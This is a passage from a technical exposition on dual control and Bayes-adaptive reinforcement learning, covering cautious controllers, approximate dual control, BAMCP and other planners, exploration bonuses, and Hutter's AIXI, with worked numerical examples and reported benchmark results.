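The optimal first input is about 1.2 or −1.2, since only the square of the input matters here. The controller learns more from an input of 3, but that input adds more to the cost of the first step than the knowledge saves on the second. A small input u adds u² to the cost of the first step and takes about 11u² off the second. Zero is therefore worse than any nearby input, although it is the best choice for the first step alone.

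A controller that knew the gain would incur only the loss due to noise, an expected total of 2. A controller that never acts has an expected loss 19 higher. About 16.5 of that difference comes from not knowing the gain, and the other 2.5 comes from bad planning.

### The cautious controller that switches itself off

In the last example, the cautious controller never acts, so it never learns that it could. *On the Turn Off Phenomenon in Adaptive Control* (Wittenmark, 1971) is a report on this problem, and *Stochastic Control Theory and Some of Its Industrial Applications* (Åström, 1975) explains how it develops. When the estimate of the gain is poor, the cautious controller uses small inputs. Small inputs provide little information, so the next estimate may be worse, and the input shrinks again. The control signal can then stay at zero for long periods.

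A mean near 0 can also stall learning. With m = 0.1, P = 1 and x = 3, the cautious input is only −0.30, and it lowers the variance from 1 to 0.92. If the gain is constant, the controller keeps learning, though slowly. The input is also proportional to x, so the controller becomes active again once noise has carried the system far from its target. But if the gain drifts enough to add more than 0.08 to the variance at each step, the controller becomes less certain even while it acts. The lecture slides *Stochastic Adaptive Control* (DTU Compute, 2025) accordingly recommend cautious controllers for constant or nearly constant systems and call them unsuitable for time-varying systems in general.

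Rothschild's seller also stops learning, but only after weighing the future benefit of another test, which the cautious controller never does.

Feldbaum (1962), in *On optimal control of Markov processes*, found that when a system's characteristics change at random, the optimal controller stores new information while its old information becomes obsolete. It therefore can't finish its experiments early and rely on the results. Cervin (1998), in *Dual Control of an Integrator Using Neuro-Dynamic Programming*, computed an approximately optimal controller for a system like the one above but with a time-varying gain. It performed much better than either a certainty-equivalence controller or a cautious one.

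### Why the optimal rule has no formula

The cautious rule has a one-line formula, but adding a second step requires a numerical search. The cost of the last step contains the ratio P/(m² + P), and from one step earlier the mean m is random. Averaging this ratio gives an expression involving the tail of the normal distribution, even when the belief starts at mean 0, so the best input has to be found numerically. With three steps left, the controller would have to average the resulting minimum over another set of observations and minimise again. Lindoff, Holst and Wittenmark (1999), in *Analysis of Approximations to Dual Control*, identify this alternation of minimising and averaging as the reason dual control is intractable.

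For one unknown gain, a computer can still solve the problem on a grid, because the belief state is only three numbers, x, m and P. *Dual Control of an Integrator with Unknown Gain* (Åström and Helmersson, 1986) did this for the system described here. Wang and colleagues recently solved a related problem with a discount factor of 0.5, in which the best input equals the unknown parameter itself. They used 9,801 belief states and 401 inputs, and simplified the noise to two values. The optimal input differed noticeably from the estimate only where the estimate was small and its variance was large. Elsewhere, the input that was best for the current step was already informative enough.

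The grid soon becomes too large as the number of unknown parameters grows. Describing the belief about six parameters takes 6 means and 21 variances and covariances. Three more numbers describe the visible position, so the belief state has 30 dimensions, and a grid with ten values in each dimension would contain 10³⁰ belief states. In 1975 Åström put the limit for a numerical solution at one or perhaps two parameters.

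### Approximations that keep learning in the plan

Venkatasubramanian, Köhler and colleagues (2020), in *Robust Dual Control based on Gain Scheduling*, distinguish two ways to make the problem manageable. A designer can approximate the dynamic programming, so that the plan still accounts for future learning, or add probing by a separate rule.

Bar-Shalom and Tse approximated the recursion. For each candidate input, their method predicts a path for the system and approximates the later costs around that path by a quadratic function. This splits the cost into the path's cost without uncertainty, a caution term and a probing term. The probing term weights the variances that will remain when later decisions are made, so it falls when an input improves later estimates. The method took about 45 seconds on a mainframe of the time to handle a 20-step problem with a three-dimensional state and six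 unknown parameters.

Other methods solve the recursion only for belief states that are likely to occur. *Approximate Dynamic Programming Strategy for Dual Adaptive Control* first simulates the system under several controllers and records the belief states they reach. It then applies the recursion only to those states and estimates the values of the states between them, with a penalty to keep the estimates reliable.

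Bar-Shalom and Tse tested their controller on two-step problems with a constant disturbance that pushed the system away from its target. They ran 10,000 simulations for each first input they compared. In one problem, the belief about the gain had mean 0 and variance 0.5. Four rival methods, including certainty equivalence, set the first input to zero and had an average loss of 24.10. The approximate dual controller set it to 2.40, which reduced the average loss to 18.70. The optimal first input was 1.67, with an average loss of 17.60. The approximation therefore achieved about five sixths of the possible reduction, although it probed with a larger input than was optimal.

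With a mean of −0.5 instead, probing hardly mattered. The optimal cost was 12.50, compared with 17.18 for certainty equivalence. A controller that allowed for its present uncertainty but planned as if no more observations would arrive achieved 12.53, slightly better than the dual controller's 12.65. Bar-Shalom and Tse attribute this partly to *accidental learning*, in which the inputs needed to counter a disturbance also provide information about the gain. They found no method that was best in all seven problems, and thought longer horizons were needed to judge the value of probing.

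A recent method looks two steps ahead at every step. Wang, Colin and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Dynamic Programming for Exploration*, studied a problem in which the best input is −θ for an unknown parameter θ, and an input u produces the observation θu plus noise of variance 1. If the belief about θ has mean m and variance P, the first of two inputs should minimise

u² + 2mu + P/(1 + Pu²).

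The first two terms are smallest when u = −m, the certainty-equivalence input. The third is the variance that will remain, which a large input reduces. For a belief with mean 0.1 and variance 2, the certainty-equivalence input is −0.1, but the whole expression is smallest at about −0.76. With mean 5 and the same variance, the minimum is at −5.008, very close to the certainty-equivalence input of −5. The formula adds much exploration only when the certainty-equivalence input would provide little information. With mean 0, it adds none unless the variance is above 1.

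Wang, Colin and colleagues then compared this rule over ten steps with five others, including certainty equivalence, Thompson sampling and an upper-confidence-bound rule. They used twelve configurations, sampling 500 true parameters and 500 noise sequences for each parameter. They call the rule's performance encouraging, but warn that no approximate method is guaranteed to perform best consistently over long horizons.

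### Approximations with a separate probing term

A designer can avoid looking ahead by adding a term to the cautious controller's loss function that reflects the quality of the parameter estimates, an approach Wittenmark describes in a later review. The term must depend on the input being chosen, or it won't affect the choice. It resembles the exploration bonuses used in Markov decision processes. Designers can also draw on the theory of experimental design, the study of which inputs make an estimate most accurate.

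The weight of the extra term is hard to choose. In the two-step example with mean 0 and both variances equal to 1, suppose the controller minimises the next step's expected cost plus λP′. The minimum is at u² = √λ − 1 if λ is above 1, and at u = 0 otherwise. Starting at 3, a weight of about 6 gives the optimal input of 1.2. Starting at 1, the optimal input is only about 0.44, which requires a weight of about 1.4. If the controller keeps the weight of 6 there, its expected total cost is about 5.7, compared with 5 for doing nothing and 4.87 for the optimum. A fixed weight that works well in one position can therefore make probing worse than doing nothing in another, because the weight doesn't reflect what the information is worth there.

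Changing the objective can also lead to an explicit solution. In *On Minimax Optimal Dual Control for Fully Actuated Systems*, Rantzer (2025) replaces the belief with an opponent who chooses the unknown system and the disturbances to maximise the cost, and derives an explicit controller that both explores and exploits. This controller protects against the worst case but does not in general attain the Bayes-optimal value for any particular belief.

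Many industrial controllers have worked without deliberate probing. Åström reports that non-dual controllers based on certainty equivalence, which estimate the system's parameters as they run, had already been used on paper machines, an ore crusher and a supertanker's autopilot. In the simple cases he analyses, if such a controller settles down and keeps the system stable, it ends up using the rule it would have used had it known the parameters. Accidental learning probably helps, since frequent disturbances force the controller to keep acting. Both certainty-equivalent and cautious controllers have trouble when the gain can change sign, because the estimated gain then passes through zero.

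### When learning and control separate

Uncertainty alone does not make probing worthwhile. Suppose that the gain is known to be 1 but the position is hidden, and the controller sees it only through a sensor with error variance r. Its belief about the position is normal with mean x̂ and variance S. The expected cost of the next step is

(x̂ + u)² + S + σ²,

and after the next measurement the variance is

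S′ = (S + σ²)r/(S + σ² + r).

The input does not appear in the second formula because it shifts the position by a known amount, which the controller can add to its estimate. With all three variances equal to 1, S′ is 2/3 whatever the controller does. The uncertainty still lowers expected utility, but no input can reduce it, so the controller should choose u = −x̂, as if the estimate were the true position.

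This holds for any known linear system with normally distributed noise and a quadratic cost. By the *separation theorem*, which Åström reviews, the optimal input is a fixed linear function of the best estimate of the state. One part of the controller computes the estimate with a Kalman filter, and another part, which can be designed separately, computes the linear function as if the state were visible. The theorem also covers an unknown constant push on the system, treated as an extra hidden state, because the input does not affect how much the controller learns about it. An unknown gain is different because it multiplies the input, so the input affects how much the controller learns about the gain.

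In control theory, the control has *no dual effect* if past inputs do not influence the uncertainty of the estimate. *State-Dependent Observation Noise Reintroduces Epistemic Value in Linear-Gaussian Active Inference* (2026) examines how a small change to the sensor breaks this condition. If measurements are more accurate in some positions than in others, the controller affects what it learns by choosing where to go, even when it knows the dynamics perfectly.

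Certainty equivalence can be optimal even when there is a dual effect. A classical proof appeared to rule this out, but Derpich and Yüksel found a flaw in the proof and constructed a counterexample, a system in which inputs change the uncertainty of the estimate but the optimal controller can still treat the estimate as the truth.

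## Planning in an unknown Markov decision process

A controller that knows everything about a system except its gain needs only two numbers to describe its belief, but a robot in an unfamiliar building needs many more, because every action in every room may lead somewhere different. The robot also has to travel before it can learn anything about a distant room.

If the building is modeled as a Markov decision process, the robot can plan over belief states. Richard Bellman and Robert Kalaba studied this kind of planning in 1959. J. J. Martin developed it in *Bayesian Decision Problems and Markov Chains* (1967), and Michael Duff's 2002 thesis addressed the computation. Researchers now call the problem, enlarged to include beliefs, a *Bayes-adaptive Markov decision process*.

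### When the agent must travel to learn

The known option pays 0.5 per round, and the untested one pays either 1 or 0, with a probability of 0.4 that it is good. The two options are now two steps apart. The agent starts at the known option, and each step takes a round and pays nothing.

With 20 rounds, an agent that walks over and finds the option good earns 18. If the option is bad, the agent has used three rounds and needs two more to walk back, which leaves 15 rounds that earn 0.5 each. The trip is worth 0.4 × 18 + 0.6 × 7.5 = 11.7 on average, compared with 10 for staying. With ten rounds, the trip is worth 0.4 × 8 + 0.6 × 2.5 = 4.7 and staying is worth 5, so the agent should stay.

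A method that considers only the information from the next action never makes the trip, because the first step reveals nothing. The Gittins index doesn't apply, because walking towards one option changes how long it takes to reach the other.

### Counting transitions

The *chain* is a standard test problem with five states in a row and two actions. "Forward" moves the agent to the next state or, if it is already in the last state, keeps it there and gives a reward of 10. "Back" returns it to the first state and gives a reward of 2. Each action has the other's effect with probability 0.2. The agent doesn't know any of the transition probabilities.

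A *Dirichlet belief* extends the Beta belief from two outcomes to any number. For each state s and action a, the agent keeps a count ψ(s, a, s′) for every possible next state s′. The probability of moving to s′ is that count divided by the total:

P(s′ | s, a, ψ) = ψ(s, a, s′) ÷ Σ ψ(s, a, x), summed over all states x.

After the move, Bayes' rule adds 1 to ψ(s, a, s′) and leaves the other counts unchanged. The pair (s, ψ) is the belief state. This formula gives all the transition probabilities between belief states, so the enlarged process is completely known, and its optimal policy is the Bayes-optimal policy for the original problem.

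In his experiments with the chain, Dimitrakakis set every starting count to 1/5, so each of the five possible next states has probability 0.2. Suppose the agent goes forward from the first state and reaches the second. The second state's count rises to 1.2 and the total to 2, so the second state now has probability 0.6 and each of the others 0.1. If the agent slips on its next attempt from the first state and stays there, the counts become 1.2, 1.2, 0.2, 0.2 and 0.2, and the first two states have probability 0.4 each.

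Larger starting counts make the agent's probability estimates change more slowly. With a count of 5 for each state, the first observation would raise the probability only from 0.2 to 6/26, or about 0.23. The agent also keeps separate counts for different starting states, so it learns nothing about going forward from the second state by going forward from the first.

### How hard the enlarged problem is

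In the chain, each step has ten possible continuations, from two actions and five next states, so there are 10¹⁰⁰ possible histories after 100 steps. Many of them give the same counts, because the order of the transitions doesn't matter. The 100 transitions can be spread over the 50 counts in at most 7 × 10³⁹ ways. This is far fewer than the number of histories, but still too many to solve the problem exactly, even with only five states.

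A better algorithm is unlikely to remove the difficulty in general. Suppose an agent could be in any of several equally likely environments, each a corridor with n junctions where it turns left or right. Each environment has its own short list of rewarded turns, such as right at junction 2, left at junction 5 and right at junction 9. If the agent makes any turn on the list, it gets a reward of 1 and the process ends. Otherwise it continues to the next junction.

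Until the reward arrives, the agent sees the same thing in every environment. A deterministic policy is therefore a fixed list of n turns, and its value is the share of environments in which it makes at least one lucky turn. Deciding whether some policy has a value of 1 is the satisfiability problem, the problem of whether a formula's true-or-false variables can be set so that every clause holds. This problem is NP-complete, so it has no efficient algorithm unless P = NP, which most computer scientists doubt.

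Each corridor is easy for an agent that knows which one it is in, so the known-environment bound is always 1. The problem is hard only because the agent must use one policy for all of them. Approximating the Bayes-optimal value is also hard. If every list names turns at three different junctions, turning at random succeeds 7/8 of the time on average. For these problems, a theorem of Johan Håstad implies that no efficient algorithm can distinguish a Bayes-optimal value of 1 from one barely above 7/8, unless P = NP.

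If coin flips that the agent can see decide every other turn, the problem becomes PSPACE-complete. This means it is among the hardest problems that a computer can solve with an amount of memory polynomial in the size of the input, though the time needed may be exponential. In 1987, Christos Papadimitriou and John Tsitsiklis proved that planning over a limited horizon with a hidden state is also PSPACE-complete, and an unknown environment is a hidden state that never changes.

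These results concern the worst case, and many practical problems are easier. Still, the results mean that a general method must give up either exactness or speed.

### Searching with sampled environments

Guez, Silver and Dayan (2012), in *Efficient Bayes-Adaptive Reinforcement Learning using Sample-Based Search*, introduced an algorithm called BAMCP (Bayes-adaptive Monte-Carlo planning). It estimates the value of each action by simulating many futures. It stores the results in a search tree in which each node is a possible history, starting from the agent's present situation. Before each real action, the algorithm repeats these steps until its time runs out:

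1. Draw one environment from the current belief. In the chain, this means drawing a full set of transition probabilities.
2. Starting at the root of the tree, choose the action with the highest score Q(h, a) + c √(log N(h) ÷ N(h, a)). Here Q(h, a) is the average return of earlier simulations that took action a after history h, N(h) counts the visits to h, and N(h, a) counts how often the search tried a there.
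3. Draw the next state from the environment chosen in step 1 and move to the node for the longer history. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the simulation reaches a history that is not yet in the tree.
4. Add that history to the tree and continue with a simple default policy until later rewards are too heavily discounted to matter.
5. Update the average return of every action taken inside the tree.

The agent then takes the action with the highest average at the root, observes the real outcome, updates its belief and starts a new search.

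The score in step 2 is the upper confidence bound rule from the bandit literature, used here to allocate computing time instead of patients. The search spends most of its time on actions that look good, but it keeps returning to the others.

In the experiments, the default policy acted at random half the time and otherwise followed values that the agent had learned from its real experience by a standard method. Guez and colleagues also drew each transition probability only when a simulation needed it, instead of drawing a complete environment. This made the algorithm 35 times faster in a maze.

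### Why the tree needs no belief updates

The recursion over belief states requires a new belief after every simulated observation, but BAMCP uses Bayes' rule only at the root, where it samples one model from the posterior for each simulation. It still converges to the Bayes-optimal value because models that make a history more likely reach it more often, so the sampled models that reach a history are distributed according to the posterior given that history.

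Suppose an action succeeds 80 per cent of the time in environment A and 20 per cent of the time in environment B, and the agent thinks A and B equally likely. Of 1,000 simulations that begin with this action, about 500 use A and 500 use B. About 400 succeed in A and about 100 in B. The node for "one success" therefore receives about 500 simulations, and about 80 per cent of them use A, which matches the probability Bayes' rule gives for A after one success.

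Of those 500 simulations, 320 + 20 = 340, or 68 per cent, succeed again if they repeat the action. In the average environment the figure would be 50 per cent after any history. The tree therefore contains the effect of learning, even though each simulation uses a fixed environment.

The drawn environment must not influence the search's choice of action. If the search took the action only in simulations that used A, the node for one success would contain only A, and the agent would wrongly become certain of A after a single success. In the ten-round problem, the agent would keep putting off the untested option if the search chose the best action for each drawn environment. BAMCP chooses actions from the averages stored at each history, so simulations that share a history follow the same rule whichever environment they use.

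Thompson sampling acts on a single draw from the belief, whereas BAMCP averages the results of thousands of draws before it acts.

The average at a node starts too low because early simulations try bad actions below it. As the search shifts towards better actions, these early results count for less. Guez and colleagues prove that the value at the root converges to the Bayes-optimal value, apart from a small error from cutting off distant rewards. The remaining bias falls roughly in proportion to (log N)/N, where N is the number of simulations.

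They also tested the algorithm on bandit problems, where the Gittins index gives the exact answer. Convergence was slow only when two actions were nearly equal. In one case, the uncertain option had an index of 0.5044 against a sure payment of 0.5. The wrong choice lowers the total value of about 10.09 by 0.0044, so slow convergence does little harm.

The theorem does not specify how many simulations are enough. Guez and colleagues acknowledge that the search has no guarantee after a finite time, and that it can miss a good policy for long periods if the policy lies in a region of mostly low rewards. The theorem's example condition requires c above 20 for rewards of up to 1 and a discount factor of 0.95. Their experiments used c = 3, so the proof as stated doesn't cover the settings they ran.

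### Results in 2012

Guez and colleagues compared BAMCP with three other methods on four small problems. SBOSS draws several environments from the belief and combines them optimistically. BFS3 searches a tree of belief states using upper and lower bounds. BEB adds a bonus for rarely tried actions.

The double loop has nine states and two circular routes, one twice as rewarding as the other. Each of the two grids has a single rewarding square opposite the start. Dearden's maze has 264 states, and the agent must collect up to three flags before it reaches a goal. The table gives each method's average total reward at its best settings.

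| Method | Double loop | 5 × 5 grid | 10 × 10 grid | Dearden's maze |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BAMCP | 387.6 | 72.9 | 32.7 | 965.2 |
| SBOSS | 371.5 | 59.3 | 21.8 | 671.3 |
| BFS3 | 382.2 | 66 | 10.4 | 240.9 |
| BEB | 386 | 67.5 | 10 | 184.6 |

BAMCP's lead was small on the first two problems and large on the other two, where rewards are many steps away. BFS3 did badly in the maze because its upper bounds stay too high until the tree is as deep as the shortest solution, even if a simulation has already found the goal. In BAMCP, one successful simulation immediately raises the averages along its path. Guez and colleagues also quote a result of 817.6 in the maze for an older method, which they did not run and had no timing for.

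The scores are total rewards in particular environments, whereas BAMCP plans to maximize discounted reward averaged over its belief. They are evidence that BAMCP is a good learning algorithm, but they don't measure how close it came to the Bayes-optimal value. Each decision took up to 1.5 seconds in the maze and one second in the grids.

A further test used an infinite grid in which each row and column had its own unknown richness. The probability of a reward on a square was the product of its row's and column's richness, so visiting one square gave the agent information about others. No simple formula exists for updating the agent's belief about these values, so each update requires a slow approximate calculation. A search that updated the belief at every node would repeat this calculation each time, while BAMCP needed it only at the root. Rewards rose with more planning time and fell when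 Guez and colleagues gave the agent a belief with the rows and columns swapped.

### Straight lines over beliefs

BEETLE, which Pascal Poupart and colleagues published in 2006, does most of its planning in advance. It uses the fact that V* is the maximum of many linear functions, one for each policy. Two of these functions were enough to give V* in the ten-round problem. A larger problem needs far too many, so BEETLE samples beliefs that the agent might reach and keeps a good linear function for each one.

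At any other belief, the highest of the stored functions gives a lower bound on V*, because each represents a policy the agent could follow. The bound can be loose far from the sampled beliefs. According to Dimitrakakis, nobody had found sufficient conditions for the method to be optimal.

### Planning with less of the belief

Faster methods solve an ordinary Markov decision process with five states instead of one with 10³⁹ belief states. They differ in which ordinary process they choose.

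Average-environment planning uses the probabilities from the Dirichlet counts and holds the counts fixed. When the options are two steps apart, an agent planning this way expects 0.4 per round from the untested option and never goes to it.

Thompson sampling acts on a single draw from the belief, and its performance depends on how long the agent keeps that draw. With 20 rounds left, an agent that draws "good" sets out for the untested option. If it draws again after every step, it turns back unless it draws "good" twice more, once on the way and once on arrival. The probability of both is 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.16. An agent that keeps its draw until it has tried the option won't turn back early, but one that keeps a draw for too long fails to use what it has learned since.

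An *exploration bonus* is extra reward for actions the agent has seldom tried. BEB plans in the average environment and adds β/(1 + n) to the reward of each action, where n is the number of times the agent has tried that action plus the sum of the action's starting counts. The bonus counts as real reward during planning, so the agent may head for a distant untested action even though the first steps towards it reveal nothing.

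The size of the bonus is hard to choose. Suppose the untested option carries a bonus of b per round. The planner holds the belief fixed, so it counts b for every round it spends there, even though a single try would resolve the uncertainty. With 20 rounds, it makes the trip if 18 × (0.4 + b) exceeds 10, which requires b above 0.156. With 10 rounds, it makes the trip if 8 × (0.4 + b) exceeds 5, which requires b above 0.225. Only a bonus between these values gives the right decision in both cases. Guez and colleagues found that BEB needed a different β in each problem to get its best result, and that more planning time didn't help it.

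### Getting stuck or exploring too much

Dimitrakakis compared average-environment planning with Thompson sampling on the chain, over 10,000 runs of 1,000 steps each. He also tested his own method, which recomputes a memoryless policy at intervals. In this experiment, each policy was chosen to do well across several sampled environments.

An agent that knew how the chain worked would always go forward. It would earn a long-run average of 0.8⁵ × 10 + 0.2 × 2 = 3.68 per step, or nearly 3,700 in total. An agent that always went back would earn about 1,600.

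| Planning method | Average total reward | Range of the middle 80% of runs | Average discounted reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average environment | 3,287 | 2,518–3,842 | 26.64 |
| One sampled environment | 3,166 | 2,748–3,582 | 28.50 |
| Eight sampled environments | 3,358 | 2,932–3,800 | 29.65 |
| Sixteen sampled environments | 3,376 | 2,946–3,830 | 29.95 |

Average-environment planning often got stuck with an inferior policy, which explains its long tail of bad runs. With one sampled environment, the agent explored far too much, because a single sample can by chance have large rewards somewhere the agent has rarely been, and the agent then goes there to check. Several samples seldom overestimate the rewards in the same place. With more samples, the agent explored less, yet got stuck in fewer than 1 per cent of runs.

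The two measures rank the first two methods differently. The discount factor was 0.95, so a reward 100 steps away has a weight of less than 0.006, and the last column mostly reflects rewards from the first few dozen steps. On that measure, planning with a single sample did better than planning with the average environment. An agent that knew the chain would expect a discounted total of about 61. The best method earned only about half of this, because most of the steps with significant weight had passed before the agent learned what to do.

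BEETLE scored 1,754 on the chain, a figure that Dimitrakakis took from the original publication. This is little better than always going back. BEETLE beat average-environment planning on the chain when it started with stronger prior knowledge. A method that accounts for learning when it plans can still lose to a cruder one if its approximation is poor or its belief is vague.

### A bonus that replaces uncertain rewards

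An ordinary bonus adds to the agent's estimate of the reward, which may itself be badly wrong after a few tries. Ma and Lee (2025), in *EUBRL*, replace part of the estimate instead. Let r be the estimated reward of an action, E a measure of how uncertain the agent is about the action's effects, and u the ratio of E to its largest possible value. The agent plans in the average environment with the reward

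(1 − u) r + u E.

In one version, E is 1 divided by the square root of the number of tries. With a maximum of 1, an action with four tries has u = 0.5, so the planner uses 0.5r + 0.25. After 100 tries, it uses 0.9r + 0.01. The agent starts by seeking information almost regardless of reward and gradually shifts to earning reward.

On the chain, EUBRL earned an average of 3,473 over 500 runs, compared with 3,158 for Thompson sampling and 3,078 for average-environment planning. Three older bonus methods scored between 3,430 and 3,465. EUBRL's lead over the best of them is only half a standard error, so this test shows that a bonus helps, but not that EUBRL's bonus is better than the older ones. Thompson sampling also scored higher than average-environment planning, the reverse of Dimitrakakis's order, but the gap of 80 is about 1.4 standard errors and could be chance.

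The methods' results differ more clearly on the double loop. Always taking the better route earns 400, and always taking the worse route earns 200. EUBRL earned 395, BEB 386 and Thompson sampling 377. Average-environment planning earned 233, so it must have spent most of its time on the worse route.

Ma and Lee also tested larger problems with distant rewards. In some of these, the agent needed fewer steps when all states shared one set of transition counts, because movement works the same way in every state. Sharing counts requires the designer to know that the states resemble each other.

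EUBRL approximates Bayes-optimal planning, but its guarantees concern regret, not how close the approximation is. Ma and Lee prove that, for a broad class of priors, its worst-case regret grows nearly as slowly as any method can achieve. This holds only for long runs. For a chain with five states and a discount factor of 0.95, their condition requires about 5,000 steps, but the runs on the chain lasted 1,000.

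They also prove that the method can fail. With two options and a prior that is confidently wrong, the measured uncertainty is low from the start, so the agent gets almost no bonus and may keep choosing the worse option forever. A Bayes-optimal agent with the same prior might also neglect the better option, as Rothschild's seller can.

### Learning values without a model of transitions

Counting transitions is impractical when the state is a camera image or a long customer record. For a shop with many products and types of customer, Ghavamzadeh and colleagues suggest *model-free* methods, which look for a good policy without representing the transition probabilities.

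Fellows and colleagues built a model-free method, the Bayesian Exploration Network (BEN), that keeps a belief about a single number, the next reward plus the discounted value of the best action afterwards. They illustrate the benefit of working in fewer dimensions with a standard example from statistics, in which estimating a bell-shaped distribution to a given accuracy takes 842,000 samples in ten dimensions and 19 in two.

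They prove that a belief about this number can still lead to a Bayes-optimal policy, provided the value function depends on the whole history. BEN summarises the history with a recurrent neural network, which updates a fixed-size memory after each observation. A second network represents the chance variation in the number, and a third represents the agent's ignorance about it. Exact training would give the Bayes-optimal policy for BEN's prior and model, but in practice the networks are trained for only a few steps after each observation.

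Earlier model-free methods either hold the belief fixed while planning or average the optimal values of the possible environments. Fellows and colleagues use the tiger problem to show how badly averaging can perform. Opening the tiger's door carries a penalty of 500, opening the other door earns a reward of 10, listening carries a penalty of 1, and the discount factor is 0.9. Always listening has a value of −10, whereas the averaging method opens a door at random. They report a value of −27.5 for this, but their rewards imply −155, which strengthens their point.

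They then tested the methods in a larger version of the problem. On a 7 × 7 grid, the agent had to rescue four victims and avoid eight hazards, and it could listen for clues to their positions, which changed after each 245-step episode. The baselines were a standard non-Bayesian method with a recurrent network and BootDQN+Prior, a leading Bayesian model-free method that relies on averaged optimal values. BootDQN+Prior earned more reward than the non-Bayesian method, but it didn't learn to use listening to solve the task.

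In another experiment, BEN first saw examples of how movement works and of the average reward for opening a door at random. It explored in the early episodes to learn what the sounds meant, and in later episodes it found all the victims immediately. After training in similar simulated environments, it rescued every victim and avoided every hazard in its first episode in a new environment. A version whose values depended only on the current state and action, not on the history, kept walking into hazards.

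The last comparison is the most informative, because the two versions differ in whether they can use what they have heard. More training would not have taught the limited version to listen in order to use the information. However, Fellows and colleagues designed the task around a problem where their theory predicts this failure, so the result doesn't show how much the older methods lose on tasks where ordinary actions are informative.

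### Approximating the belief and the search together

BAMCP requires a belief from which it can sample environments, but in many problems even that is too hard to maintain. *VariBASed* (de Vries, He and colleagues, 2026) uses a neural network to convert the history into an approximate belief of a simple form. Training the network on many sampled environments lets it produce a new belief quickly when the agent acts.

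VariBASeD, the planner by de Vries and colleagues, simulates many futures in parallel. It weights each one by how promising it looks, drops those with low weights and duplicates those with high ones. A future may look promising because the agent acted well or because it was lucky, so a system that simply learned from promising futures would become too optimistic about the environment. VariBASeD therefore uses the weights to improve only the policy, not the predicted transitions and rewards.

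The method was tested on finding the best point of an unknown continuous function and on a grid with uncertain rewards. The agent had several episodes in each environment and carried its belief from each episode to the next. On a single graphics processor, the system needed less experience and less running time than earlier methods, and both improved as the planner simulated more futures.

de Vries and colleagues prove that alternating between planning and copying the planner's choices into the policy converges to the Bayes-optimal policy if every step is exact and the belief is correct. The trained system meets neither condition. Better returns from a larger search therefore show that the planning helps, but they leave open how much the agent loses through its approximate belief.

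## An agent whose belief covers every computable environment

Every planner described so far starts with a belief over a limited class of environments, such as chains with five states. If the true environment lies outside that class, the planner can never learn it. In 2000, Marcus Hutter proposed *AIXI*, a theoretical agent whose belief covers every environment that a computer program can describe. Nobody can build AIXI, but researchers use it to study what Bayes-optimality guarantees when a designer assumes almost nothing about the environment.

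### AIXI's value

AIXI's belief gives each environment μ the weight 2^(−K(μ)), where K(μ) is the *Kolmogorov complexity* of μ, the length in bits of the shortest program that computes it. An environment whose shortest program is ten bits longer than another's therefore has 1/1024 of the other's weight. Ray Solomonoff used this kind of weighting for prediction in 1964, and Hutter justifies it by Occam's razor, the preference for simple explanations. Some unequal weighting is unavoidable because infinitely many environments cannot all have the same positive weight.

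AIXI is the policy that attains

V*(ξ) = max over π of Σ 2^(−K(μ)) V(π, μ).

This is the general definition with one particular belief. The weights add up to less than 1, which changes the scale of the value but not the best policy. Rewards here lie between 0 and 1, and dividing each discounted total by the largest possible total keeps every V(π, μ) in the same range.

*From AGI to ASI* (2026) explains that AIXI is optimal in the sense that no other agent has a higher average reward across environments under these weights, though other agents can earn more in some environments. Shane Legg and Hutter proposed this average in 2007 as a measure of a policy's intelligence, so AIXI has the highest possible score by definition.

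No program can compute AIXI's actions, however much time and memory it has. To find K(μ), for example, it would have to determine which shorter programs will never produce the right output, which no program can do in every case. Leike and Hutter (2015) point out in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* that computable policies can still come arbitrarily close to AIXI's value. With a discount factor of 0.99, all rewards after the first 459 steps make up less than 1 per cent of the value. A table of AIXI's first 459 actions after every possible history would therefore come within 0.01 of the optimum. Even with only two possible observations per step, the table would have about 2⁴⁵⁹ entries, and no general procedure can fill it in.

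### Doing as well as an agent that knows the environment

In 2002, Hutter proved several guarantees for the Bayes-optimal policy π* over any countable class of environments. One is *Pareto optimality*, the modest guarantee that no other policy does at least as well everywhere and better somewhere. He also bounded how much another policy can gain over π* in one environment by doing worse in another. Suppose environment A has a program three bits shorter than environment B's, so its weight is eight times as large. A policy that earns 0.05 less than π* in A, and no less anywhere else, can earn at most 0.4 more in B. If it earns 0.05 less in B instead, it can earn at most 0.00625 more in A.

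A more useful guarantee compares the Bayes-optimal policy π* with the informed optimum, the best value achievable by an agent that knows the true environment. A policy is *self-optimising* over a class if its average reward per step approaches the informed optimum in every environment of the class as the horizon grows. Hutter proved that if some policy is self-optimising over a class, then π* is too.

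The proof is short. Suppose a rival policy falls short of the informed optimum by at most δ in every environment, so its weighted average shortfall is at most δ. The Bayes-optimal policy has the highest weighted average value, so its average shortfall is also at most δ. In the true environment μ₀, its shortfall times the weight ξ(μ₀) is one part of this average, and no part is negative. The shortfall in μ₀ is therefore at most

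δ ÷ ξ(μ₀).

If the true environment has weight 1/1000 and δ is 0.00001, the Bayes-optimal policy comes within 0.01 of the informed optimum. A longer horizon brings δ closer to zero without changing the initial weight. The argument also works if the rival approaches the optimum faster in some environments than in others.

The theorem requires a self-optimising rival. Hutter found one for *ergodic* Markov decision processes, in which some policy keeps returning to every state. With a horizon of m steps, the rival acts at random for about m^(2/3) steps, estimates the transition probabilities and then follows the best policy for its estimates. If m is a million, it acts at random for 10,000 steps, or 1 per cent of the total, and its estimates are then accurate to about 1 per cent, apart from a constant factor. As m grows, the fraction of random steps and the estimation error both shrink, so the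 rival approaches the informed optimum and, by the theorem, so does the Bayes-optimal policy.

With discounting, Hutter's result for ergodic processes requires the agent to look further ahead as it gets older. This happens if the reward at step k has a weight of 1/k². At step 1,000, about half the remaining weight lies more than 1,000 steps ahead, and at step 1,000,000, about half lies more than 1,000,000 steps ahead. With a constant discount factor of 0.99, half the remaining weight always lies within the next 69 steps. Hutter's result does not cover constant discounting, so it is compatible with Rothschild's seller settling on the wrong price.

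### Two doors

Suppose an agent must choose between two doors and can never go back. In environment L, the left door leads to a reward of 1 at every later step and the right door to a reward of 0. In environment R, the rewards are swapped. If the agent thinks L and R are equally likely, every policy has a value of 1/2. An agent that knew the environment would get a value of 1.

The agent learns which environment it is in from the first reward, but by then it can no longer use the knowledge. The entire loss of 1/2 comes from not knowing the environment before choosing, so better planning would not reduce it. A free inspection before the choice would be worth 1/2.

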